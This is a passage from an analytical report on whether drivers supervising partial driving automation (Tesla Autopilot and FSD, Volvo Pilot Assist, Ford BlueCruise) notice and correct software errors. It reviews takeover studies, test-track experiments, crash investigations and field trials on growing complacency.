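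It is unclear whether this affects Tesla's comparison. According to the owner's manual, the drowsiness warning works only when self-driving is off, so Tesla must have counted the 701 events in some other way, perhaps by running the detector without showing the alert. The comparison favours FSD if steering contributed to the count for manual driving, but steering creates no bias if Tesla counted only yawns, blinks and similar signs in both modes. The bias would explain the whole difference only if about two-thirds of the events in manual driving depended on how the driver steered.

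Tesla did not match the two groups by driver, trip or time of day either. People may drive by hand more at night or late in a long trip, when they are sleepier. But the gap is probably too large for time of day to explain all of it. Suppose fatigue events occur 3 times per 1,000 miles at night and 0.3 times by day, whichever mode the car is in. To produce Tesla's rates, 38 per cent of the manual miles and only about 5 per cent of the FSD miles would have to be at night.

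The choice of miles is another possible source of bias. The study covers about 0.13 per cent of the highway miles that Tesla's customers drove with FSD that year and 0.02 per cent of those they drove manually, and Tesla does not explain how it selected them. The study's 95 per cent confidence interval for the IRR, 0.31 to 0.36, reflects only the number of events and not these biases.

Tesla has also begun encouraging sleepy drivers to switch from manual driving to FSD. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that since a software update in September 2025, a manual driver who seems tired may see the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." If the driver accepts, the drowsiness event counts against manual driving, and the miles the sleepy driver then travels count as FSD miles. This could raise the FSD fatigue rate if the monitoring system still detects the sleepiness, or hide the problem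 if it doesn't. NHTSA has raised the more basic concern that Tesla recommends turning on FSD when the driver may be unable to supervise it continuously.

FSD may well make highway driving less tiring, but Tesla's figures do not give a reliable estimate of how much. Even a reliable estimate would mainly concern alertness rather than vigilance.

### Looking at the road and noticing a hazard

To correct a software error, a supervisor has to look in the right direction, notice that something is wrong and act soon enough. A camera can measure only the first of these. For hazards that the driver must see, the chance of noticing one is roughly

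chance of looking at the road × chance of noticing the hazard while looking.

The vigilance effect could be real even though supervisors look away from the road more, but they would have to see considerably more when they do look, or choose safer moments to look away. Suppose people driving by hand look at the road 95 per cent of the time and notice 80 per cent of the hazards that appear while they are looking, or 76 per cent of all hazards. Supervisors who look at the road only 85 per cent of the time would have to notice about 89 per cent of the hazards that appear while they are looking to do equally well.

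To some extent, drivers choose when to look away from the road based on the driving conditions. In the Mercedes study, they were less likely to use maps, lists and most other parts of the touchscreen on bends, and their glances at it were shorter at higher speeds. This helps with dangers they can predict, but it helps less when the system makes an error on a straight, quiet road, where looking away seems safest.

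Looking ahead doesn't guarantee that a driver will notice a hazard either. A gaze camera typically assigns everything beyond the windscreen to one or a few large areas, so a driver watching the car in front may get the same score as one who has spotted a child between parked cars. The camera would also record three seconds of attention if a driver looked at a red light for that long, assumed that the software had detected it, and realized too late that the car was not slowing down.

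Less time looking at the road can be a sign that a driver has become more involved. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied 14 people using Super Cruise over 5,514 miles, during which the system switched itself off 265 times. The median share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 91 per cent before it switched off to 69 per cent afterwards, probably because they were looking at the dashboard to find out what had happened. They were slower to take over if their hands were off the wheel, which was the case more than three-quarters of the time, according to the team's conference paper, *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*.

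Gaze is therefore better evidence of inattention than of attention. A driver who has been looking at a phone for five seconds is almost certainly not supervising the car, while one who is facing the road may or may not be. The long glances away from the road in the Autopilot and Mercedes studies are thus stronger evidence than a single check before a lane change, but they don't show how many errors drivers miss while looking away.

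## Whether drivers catch the errors that matter

Looking away from the road matters only if it makes drivers miss the system's errors, and an MIT study of Autopilot found no late responses. Its recordings came from the same project that showed Tesla drivers glancing away for longer with Autopilot on. Both findings can be true if drivers look back at the road in time. But on a Volvo test track, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, and American crash investigators have described drivers who did not respond to a stationary car straight ahead.

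### Thousands of takeovers and none too late

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Lex Fridman and colleagues, 2019) examined what drivers did around the moment they took over from Autopilot. Cameras in 21 Teslas filmed the driver, the cabin and the road ahead over 323,384 miles, about 112,000 of them (34.8 per cent) on Autopilot. The researchers examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot switched off, roughly one every six Autopilot miles, and marked those that involved a "tricky situation", such as a bend or another car. Several people reviewed each of these until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they found no late responses. According to Business Insider, a response counted as late if it took more than a second.

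Fridman and colleagues used "functional vigilance" to mean both a driver's ability to detect a critical signal and their judgement about when to use the automation and when to drive by hand. Switching Autopilot off well before a difficult merge therefore counts as functional vigilance, as does catching a sudden swerve.

Sources give two totals for the tricky situations, 8,682 and 8,729, and the paper's abstract uses the higher one. The difference is probably the 47 corrections that the car made itself, which are reported in MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot*. In that article's breakdown, drivers reacted before the situation became a problem in 7,869 cases and corrected it rapidly in 813, which makes 8,682. MobileSyrup describes the 47 as part of the 813, but the figures add up to 8,729 only if the 47 are separate. This is consistent with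 an earlier report on the project, Della Cava's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (2018), which put the share of disengagements started by the car at 0.5 per cent, since 47 is 0.5 per cent of 8,729.

A reader's summary in Slashdot's *MIT Study* classes 90.6 per cent of the 8,682 takeovers as anticipatory reactions, 4.5 per cent as rapid responses and 4.9 per cent as "other". MobileSyrup's figure of 813 seems to combine the last two. So only about 390 cases clearly show a driver reacting quickly to something that had already started to go wrong. The other takeovers mostly show that drivers could predict where Autopilot would struggle, an ability that helps less with unexpected errors.

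The result surprised Fridman and colleagues because it contradicted earlier research on people monitoring machines. They suggested that drivers stayed alert because they knew Autopilot was imperfect and used it in situations it was not designed for. The drivers met a tricky situation every 13 miles on average. One participant wrote on Slashdot that Autopilot handled the crests of hills badly, and that on highways they watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits. These drivers were looking for common signals in familiar places, which are harder to miss than rare ones.

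### What the takeover recordings leave out

The researchers chose their recordings by finding moments when Autopilot switched off. If the car in front braked hard while the driver was looking at their lap, and Autopilot stopped a metre short of it, Autopilot would stay on and the incident would not enter the sample. The researchers could therefore detect slow takeovers but not failures to take over. Fridman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, according to Business Insider, along with the small number of drivers and the subjective judgements of timing.

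A dangerous error that the driver misses ends in a crash, which researchers would be unlikely to overlook. The sample contained no crashes, but it covered only 112,000 miles. Tesla later reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot. At that rate, a sample this size would have about a 1 in 43 chance of including a crash, so the lack of crashes is weak evidence about how well the drivers caught errors.

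The significance of finding no misses depends on how many of the 8,729 situations would have ended in a crash if nobody had intervened. If one in 100 would have, the drivers corrected about 87 dangerous errors without a miss, which makes a miss rate above about 3.4 per cent unlikely. If one in 10,000 would have, the sample probably held one dangerous error or none, and provides almost no evidence about the miss rate. Nobody has established which proportion is closer to the truth. Even the first calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the cases as independent when they came from a few dozen people.

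Those people were volunteers whom MIT recruited through flyers, social networks and owners' forums. Edward Niedermeyer, a journalist and critic of Tesla, objects to this in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, because many forum members are fans of the company and some own its shares. They might have driven carefully to make Autopilot look good. (Niedermeyer discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter.) He also complains that MIT screened and trained its participants, but this is less relevant because it concerns people who borrowed the university's cars, and the long-term Tesla drivers used their own.

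Being filmed may also have made drivers somewhat more attentive. The participant who posted on Slashdot remembered the cameras "probably 1% of the time" and paid extra attention then. This is one person's impression, but cameras that stay in a car for years are probably easier to forget than an experimenter in the passenger seat.

The car started only a small share of the takeovers. Della Cava took this as a sign that these owners were not abusing Autopilot, since abuse would have set off warnings. This is weak evidence if the cars had only the steering-wheel sensor, as seems likely. The software was also old by the time the study came out. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had even the second generation of Tesla's driver-assistance hardware, and the third generation was about to arrive.

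Musk cited the study as evidence of Autopilot's safety, although the researchers had warned against doing so. The study supports the narrower conclusion that early Autopilot owners who took over in a tricky situation usually did so in good time.

### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a car drives almost perfectly and then fails. The 106 participants worked for Volvo, but not on driving automation. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 as it followed another car around a rural test track at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, they approached an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. It was briefly visible from a bend, 14 seconds before the Volvo would reach it. The car in front later swerved around it, leaving the driver about three seconds to act.

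The team ran three experiments, each with more safeguards than the one before.

| Drivers | Instructions and reminders | What the car did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief request to supervise a "self-driving car" | Braked by itself | 6 steered away |
| 16 | Two-page manual, warnings for looking away | Nothing | 5 crashed |
| 60 | Training on the car's limits, warnings for looking away, and for half of them hands-on-wheel reminders | Nothing | 16 crashed |

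In the first experiment, only one driver began to steer before the car braked. Eleven of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Warnings largely prevented such inattention in the second experiment, where nobody looked away for as long as eight seconds or reported extreme sleepiness.

But 21 of the 76 people in the second and third experiments, or 28 per cent, still crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from 19 to 39 per cent. The five who crashed in the second experiment had looked at the road throughout the last five seconds. None had touched the wheel in the last 15 seconds, while all 11 who avoided the bag had taken hold of it. This suggests that hands on the wheel might help, but some of the drivers who crashed in the third experiment had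 their hands on the wheel.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers seeing the obstacle but expecting the car to handle it. One driver was about to steer but held back for that reason. In the second experiment, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with about 3.5 for the others. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been explaining their inaction to themselves. Still, the drivers' account resembles Lee and colleagues' simulator finding that supervising drivers looked at hazards in time but acted late.

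The setting probably made the drivers more passive than they would be on a public road. They worked for the company whose car they were testing, and two of its staff rode with them. Some said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag had deliberately left it to the car. People driving by hand sometimes run over rubbish bags too, and the experiment had no manual group for comparison. The 28 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary owners would fail to intervene, but the experiment does show that a driver can satisfy a gaze camera and still let the car crash.

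Cars also meet obstacles this way outside test tracks. Testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature describes a January 2016 crash in Handan, China, that killed Gao Yaning, who was driving a Tesla. The car in front moved right to avoid a truck stopped partly in the lane, and the Tesla hit the truck without slowing down. Gao's father believes that Autopilot was on.

The MIT and Volvo results conflict less than they seem to. The MIT drivers had frequent reminders that Autopilot was fallible and knew where it tended to fail, while the Volvo drivers had watched a car handle everything for half an hour. One reminder may not be enough, though. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers let it. Everyone in that group then had another 15 minutes to reconsider how far to trust the car, and five still hit the bag.

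### Why FSD Beta users took over

Takeover counts are a poor measure of software errors because drivers take over for many reasons. But in the interviews that Nordhoff and De Winter analysed, some users described frightening mistakes. FSD Beta steered towards a vehicle in the next lane, entered the lane for oncoming traffic, ran red lights and jerked the wheel hard enough to pull one driver's arm off the armrest. Another user said it had veered towards a car almost as soon as they first switched it on.

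Many other takeovers had little to do with danger. Users switched the system off because they were in a hurry or wanted to drive in an unfamiliar city. Some were embarrassed by what other drivers would think, and one wanted a bumper sticker blaming a student driver. Another took over near a woman walking a dog, expecting the car to miss them but turn awkwardly in front of them. Users who held the wheel firmly also switched the system off by accident when the wheel twitched.

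Sometimes even the driver can't tell whether a takeover was necessary. One user described waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, unsure whether the car would accelerate hard enough, and being "just not willing to find out". Another took over what felt like half a second before a head-on collision at 40 mph, but thought the car would probably have corrected itself. Nordhoff and De Winter say some of these interventions may have been unnecessary. The drivers were still right to intervene, since they couldn't have known that at the time.

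A takeover can even be a sign that the driver was not supervising. In Nordhoff's later account of the interviews, one person forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, and the car beeped and then told them to take over. If a log recorded only the time of each takeover, a reader could not tell this kind from a well-judged correction.

Data on the car's movements only partly show whether the driver caught an error that mattered. Gershon and colleagues sorted hundreds of takeovers from Autopilot and Super Cruise by what the car did next, and found groups in which the driver braked, accelerated or swerved to avoid something. Drivers who braked at normal highway speed were often approaching an exit or slow traffic that they could see well in advance, rather than responding to an emergency.

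Counting every takeover as a caught error makes drivers look much better at supervising than they are. Suppose drivers take over 1,000 times, ten of those takeovers prevent a crash, and they miss one other dangerous error. They have missed one of 11 dangerous errors, or 9 per cent. Counting all 1,000 takeovers as caught errors would put the miss rate at 0.1 per cent.

### Crashes that drivers had time to avoid

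NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. A car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in five seconds. The drivers in these 59 crashes had more time than Volvo's participants did after the car in front swerved, so slow reflexes are unlikely to explain the crashes.

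Some drivers had stopped supervising long before the hazard appeared. Della Cava describes a Utah crash in which a Tesla hit a stopped fire truck at 60 mph. The driver had been looking at her phone and had not paid attention to the driving for 80 seconds.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reached similar conclusions about BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free highway system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's central display just before hitting a Honda at 74 mph and killing its driver. In Philadelphia, an intoxicated driver was looking at a phone, and two people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars' systems braked or steered away, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends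 Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*.

The San Antonio hazard was avoidable. Another motorist told NTSB investigators about changing lanes to get around the stopped Honda and then, in the rear-view mirror, seeing a vehicle hit it. One driver's success does not establish how many others would have avoided the car, but crash files usually lack this kind of comparison.

In March 2026 the NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. The driver was also going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, which the NTSB blamed partly on how Ford had combined its speed control with the hands-free system. Ford, quoted by KTVZ, pointed out that the investigation had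 found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is consistent with the NTSB's findings, because a Level 2 system can work as designed and still drive into a stopped car if its driver doesn't intervene.

A drunk driver with a phone might well have crashed without BlueCruise. Two crashes are not enough to tell whether the system made a crash more likely, because investigators would also need to know how often drunk or distracted drivers crash when they steer for themselves.

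### What regulators were still investigating in late 2026

After closing the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether Tesla's recall had fixed the problem. Its main FSD investigation concerns glare, fog, dust and other conditions that can impair the cameras. In March 2026 NHTSA raised it to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), citing Reuters. NHTSA had linked nine crashes to such conditions, one of them fatal, and was reviewing six more. In several crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

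NHTSA is also examining whether FSD warns drivers in time when its cameras are performing poorly. If it doesn't, drivers have to notice the problem themselves, in conditions where their own view may also be poor.

That autumn, Lambert (2026) reported another fatal crash, in which a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed a man (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). The following month, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in NHTSA's files (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

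We can learn little about the drivers from these records. The public versions are heavily redacted, and Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all 55 documents on the FSD investigation's page were too. The word "engaged" is also ambiguous because of NHTSA's 30-second reporting window. It could describe a crash in which the driver was asleep or one in which the driver spent several seconds trying to regain control. Many crashes of other makers' cars may be missing from the records because, as KTVZ notes, federal rules don't require these systems to record crash data.

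### What records would give a miss rate

Whether an error appears in the crash files or the takeover files depends on whether the driver caught it. This is easy to see in Volvo's second experiment, because the researchers knew what all 16 drivers did when they reached the rubbish bag.

| Records kept | Avoided the bag | Hit the bag | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers only | 11 | 0 | 0% |
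| Crashes only | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| All drivers | 11 | 5 | 31% |

Researchers can't tell how often supervision works from takeovers alone, which are all successes, or from crashes alone, which are all failures. More records of either kind would not help. Even after studying a thousand crashes in which drivers ignored a visible hazard, researchers would not know how many other drivers had braked for one.

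A carmaker could estimate how often drivers miss dangerous errors by combining its crash and takeover records, if it knew what fraction of each it had examined. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes in a year that began with a software error, and two million takeovers. Analysts draw 2,000 takeovers at random, simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, and find that two would have ended in a crash. Each sampled takeover represents 1,000, so drivers corrected about 2,000 dangerous errors and missed 100, a miss rate of about 5 per cent.

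With only two cases, the true miss rate in this example could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 per cent. Analysts could narrow that range by examining a larger share of the takeovers that involved hard braking or sharp steering, and giving each of those less weight in the total. The result would also depend on the simulation, which has to predict what the software would have done and how other road users would have reacted.

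The sample must also be very large if the software rarely makes dangerous errors. If FSD makes one every 1.2 million miles, as in the middle row of the earlier illustrative table, observing 100 would take 120 million miles, more than a thousand times the Autopilot mileage in the MIT study. Tesla's North American customers drive 120 million miles with FSD in about five days, so Tesla could do this analysis, but university researchers would need its data.

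Researchers can learn more from a small fleet by including hazards that end harmlessly. Earlier road studies concentrated on crashes and near-crashes, according to *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017), which was designed to cover more than these. With video of entire trips, annotators could pick random stretches of automated driving and mark every hazard from the forward camera, without seeing the driver or knowing whether the driver took over. They would then check what the driver did. This would include cases such as a driver looking at their lap when Autopilot stopped a metre short of an obstacle. It would measure how often drivers are unprepared for a hazard. That differs slightly from the miss rate, because many of those hazards would never have caused a crash.

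Researchers can avoid the problem of sampling by planting errors, because they then know about every one. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into their X-ray images. Carmakers cannot plant dangerous errors on public roads, but they could plant harmless ones, such as signalling for a turn that isn't on the route, and record how many drivers cancel the signal and how quickly.

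## How attention changes with weeks of use and better software

If Tesla measured its drivers' miss rate today, the result might be out of date within months, because drivers get used to the system and the software changes. Both sides of the dispute could also be right at different times, since a driver might watch closely when new to flawed software but not after a year of using good software.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), an American research charity, describes a similar progression, from a novelty phase in which drivers learn and test the system to a later stage in which they may trust it too much. The idea draws on *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), which compared experienced users with newcomers. According to *New Tech Can Create Complacent Drivers*, a summary from Colorado's transport department (CDOT), experienced users were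 nearly twice as likely to be distracted with driver assistance on as with it off, while newcomers were less likely to be distracted with it on. But the two groups were different people, and their circumstances differed too. The newcomers drove leased cars for four weeks after detailed training, while the experienced users owned their cars and had no formal training. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether individual drivers change.

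### Four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist

IIHS and MIT's AgeLab lent cars to volunteers in Massachusetts for a month and filmed them. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gives the first results, from 20 people. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance but not steering. The other ten drove a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring.

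The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. At first, this happened about equally often with and without automation. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged with Pilot Assist as they had been at the start. The Evoque drivers also became more likely to look at or pick up a phone with cruise control on, but no more likely to text.

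IIHS later found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo footage, so it recoded all the footage and dropped the Evoque results because they had not gone through the same checks. The corrected figures were higher, with Volvo drivers more than three times as likely to be disengaged and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. In the corrected paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), drivers were no more disengaged with cruise control alone than when driving by hand. This suggests that drivers relax mainly when the car takes over the steering.

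The same ten Volvo drivers form the first of three groups in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), so the two studies are not independent. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project. The first update made lane centring more continuous, and the second made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. The researchers grouped drivers by software version and measured how much of their highway time they spent on visual-manual tasks, such as using a phone or touchscreen, eating and grooming.

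| Drivers | Weeks 1–2, by hand | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, by hand | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, original software | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| 10, after first update | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| 9, after second update | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The first two groups behaved as the "both right" view predicts. In the first two weeks they were distracted about half as much with Pilot Assist as when driving by hand, and in the next two weeks they were distracted more. The early reduction was not statistically significant for all tasks combined, but it was for eating, grooming and similar tasks, where the odds were 54 per cent lower in the first group and 73 per cent lower in the second.

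The researchers detected no cautious phase in the third group, whose members were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. They used the system for about two hours each in the first two weeks, compared with 10 to 15 minutes in the other groups, so they may have got used to it within days. The researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways for this group, and its training emphasized the benefits of the automation. IIHS quotes Ian Reagan, who led the study, as saying that the team could not be sure the software changes had caused the differences.

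Some of the most striking figures come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the first group used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 per cent of it, or less than four minutes. IIHS presents the figure of 17, which comes from this driving, as a change over the month, but in the 2024 paper it is a comparison between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.4 to 88. The increase with Pilot Assist over the month was about tenfold. The second group's increase in distraction is based on only 36 minutes of Pilot Assist in the last two weeks. The third group's 26 hours are much better evidence that people do other things while supervising, but they show no change over time.

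### How new Autopilot drivers learned to handle the reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* shows in more detail how drivers adapt. Each of its 14 participants borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The cars monitored them only through the steering-wheel sensor. If it detected no turning force, the screen silently showed a message and a flashing blue light for up to about 15 seconds. If the driver still didn't respond, the car began to beep, then sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

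Drivers triggered 3,858 alerts and ended 98 per cent of them during the silent stage. Between the first and fourth weeks, these silent alerts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, an incidence rate ratio (IRR) of 1.26. Alerts that went past the silent stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, an IRR of 0.36. Drivers had learned that they could ignore the wheel until the blue light appeared, nudge it and carry on. In 126 cases they used a knee or another part of the body. By the fourth week they also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

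The researchers examined the video from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it. Around silent alerts, drivers had no hands on the wheel for 33 percentage points more of this time in the fourth week than in the first, and spent 9 points more of it on activities unrelated to driving. They also looked down or over their shoulder for 9 points more of the time, but at the car's screen for 8 points less, so the time they spent looking at the road seems to have changed little.

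Drivers already had a hand on the wheel for about half of the alerts, so the alerts are a poor measure of inattention. The researchers did not examine the rest of each trip or compare it with manual driving. The study therefore shows that people learn to satisfy a monitoring system, but not how much less attentive they become overall.

Harsher penalties seemed to change behaviour. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the drop may mostly reflect a change in that driver's behaviour.

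### Getting used to the automation or to the car

People might also relax because they have got used to a borrowed car and its cameras, whether or not the automation is on. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) compared driving with and without automation to separate these explanations. Thirty people in Utah who had never used partial automation commuted for six to eight weeks in a Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo or Nissan. The researchers told them to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day each week, then compared video from that day with video from another day that week with similar weather.

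Drivers received more warnings from the automation as the weeks went by, which fits the Autopilot result. They also used their phones more, but by a similar amount with and without automation. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, perhaps because drivers were on their best behaviour.

Drivers texted more with the automation on than when they chose to drive by hand, but not significantly more than on days when they had to drive by hand. Compared with those days, only listening to the radio was more common with automation. The two comparisons probably differ because people switched the automation on in easy traffic, where they would have been more likely to text anyway. Reagan and colleagues' study had no days when drivers had to drive by hand, so it may exaggerate the effect of Pilot Assist on distraction. But growing comfort with the car cannot explain everything they found. In the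 first two groups, distraction rose by 13 and 17 percentage points with Pilot Assist, while in manual driving it rose by 5 points in one group and fell by 3 in the other.

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes a more controlled test that the same 30 people took before and after their weeks of commuting. They pressed a button whenever a device on their arm vibrated, both while supervising the system and while driving by hand. The researchers took a slower response as a sign that the driver was paying more attention to driving.

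| Road | Extra delay when supervising, before | Extra delay when supervising, after |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, busy highway | 45 ms | 20 ms |
| Winding mountain highway | 48 ms | 45 ms |

On this interpretation, new users paid more attention when supervising than when driving by hand. After several weeks, that advantage had shrunk by more than half on the easy road but had hardly changed on the difficult one. This is the best evidence that the vigilance effect can be real at first and then fade, though it had not disappeared by the end. However, the evidence depends on a button press unrelated to hazards, and recordings of brain activity showed no significant change with either automation or practice. Participants also said in surveys that they became more comfortable letting their minds wander as they got to know the system, and mind-wandering would be hard to detect with a cabin camera.

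### Systems that let the driver steer

How a system responds to the driver's input may also affect how ready people are to act. Some systems switch off lane centring when the driver turns the wheel, while others keep helping as the driver moves the car within its lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users, including Ford and Nissan owners, whose systems shared the steering, and Tesla and General Motors owners, whose systems did not.

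The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one, they were about to pass a pickup truck whose trailer was at the edge of the next lane. In another, the truck and trailer were weaving. Owners with shared steering were 40 per cent less likely than the others to say they would stay hands-free in the first case, and 48 per cent less likely in the second. They were also 26 and 29 per cent more likely, respectively, to say they would steer to one side of the lane. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about whether they would stay hands-free.

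Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to reactivate the system each time they do. Owners' beliefs about the design probably don't explain the difference, because most thought their own system shared the steering, even when it did not. Hands-free driving is not an obvious explanation either, because each group included one make with it and one without. But people chose which make to buy, and what they say they would do when shown a video may differ from what they do on the road.

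If the effect is real, carmakers should make small corrections easy. A driver could then move away from a trailer on a mild suspicion, instead of waiting until the danger seemed serious enough to justify switching the system off. Lee and colleagues found in their simulator that drivers delayed acting on hazards, and easier corrections might reduce that delay.

Shared steering is unlikely to be enough on its own. Volvo's updates also let drivers steer more before lane centring stopped, and in the last two weeks the third group's hands-off spells averaged about four seconds, compared with 11 in the first group. Yet the third group was the most distracted, so systems also need to check where drivers are looking. *Finding windows of opportunity* suggests starting alerts earlier, escalating them faster and adjusting them to how often the driver has already triggered them on that trip. This would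 make it harder for drivers to learn a fixed interval in which they can ignore the road without triggering an alert.

### How rarer errors can lead to more misses

Better software may make drivers relax, much as experience with the system does. Drivers judge the system's reliability by the errors they see. Frequent errors remind them to watch and give them practice at responding. When errors become rare, drivers get fewer reminders, expect less trouble and can glance at their phones more often without anything going wrong. Even a driver who is watching may be more likely to miss an error, because people tend to overlook things that rarely appear (the low-prevalence effect). The remaining errors may also be harder to spot if engineers have fixed the obvious ones first.

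Suppose a fleet's software makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year and drivers miss 2 per cent of them, causing 20 crashes. A new version makes only 100 such errors, but the drivers relax and miss 10 per cent, causing ten crashes. Dangerous errors have fallen tenfold and the miss rate has risen fivefold, so the crash rate from errors is

1/10 × 5 = 1/2

of what it was. The software is ten times better, but crashes from its errors have only halved. If the fleet also has 20 crashes a year with other causes, its total falls by just a quarter, from 40 to 30.

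Better software can cause more crashes only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the errors fall. A miss rate of 2 per cent can rise at most fiftyfold, to 100 per cent. So once dangerous errors are more than 50 times rarer than at the start, they must cause fewer crashes than they did then, even if drivers no longer correct any of them.

A faulty update could do more harm than these figures suggest, because drivers take time to adjust. If the next version went back to making 1,000 dangerous errors a year while drivers were still missing 10 per cent of them, errors would cause crashes at a rate of 100 a year until drivers became more careful. That is five times the rate when the software was equally bad but drivers were used to its mistakes.

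### Is FSD now good enough to make drivers complacent?

In 2026 Fred Lambert, editor of the news site Electrek, argued that FSD had reached this stage. Lambert has tested every version of Autopilot and FSD and says he always paid attention to them. In *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent*, he writes that this became harder after a few weeks of using version 14 daily, because he often travelled hundreds of miles without having to intervene. He cites data suggesting that drivers now go a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions, or roughly 30 to 40 hours of driving.

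Lambert's other main example is Raffi Krikorian, a former head of Uber's self-driving division, who was using FSD when his Tesla crashed in a turn. Lambert also blames Tesla's marketing. Tesla's official account promoted a 71-year-old with failing eyesight who had bought a Cybertruck for FSD, although someone with failing eyesight may be unable to supervise it.

One person's impression and one crash are weak evidence about millions of drivers, but Lambert's account is useful because he has used the system throughout its development and had every reason to know the risk. It suggests that knowing about complacency does not prevent it, which Parasuraman and Manzey also found in the laboratory.

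The figure of 2,000 miles between critical interventions is little help in estimating how many errors drivers miss. Tesla reports about one major collision per 6 million miles with FSD on, which would mean some 3,000 critical interventions for each major collision. Most of those interventions probably prevented something less serious or were unnecessary, so drivers could be missing far more than one in 3,000 of the software's dangerous errors. The miss rate would be about that low if every intervention had prevented a major collision, and complacency would then hardly be a problem.

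In its submission to European regulators, Tesla responds to such concerns by arguing that driver monitoring is part of the system's safety, and that the small share of lane changes preceded by a warning shows that drivers are very attentive. Camera monitoring does make it harder to generalize from the older studies. Drivers in the Autopilot study could satisfy the car by nudging the wheel while looking at a phone, but a camera can detect that they are looking down.

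However, more than a quarter of the drivers on Volvo's test track hit the obstacle despite warnings for looking away, because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera cannot correct that expectation, which grows as software improves. Tesla has also loosened its monitoring in recent versions. Tesla could reasonably argue that safer software needs less supervision, and in the example above the fleet does have fewer crashes even though its drivers miss more. But that is an argument for tolerating inattention, and it undermines the claim that cameras keep attention high.

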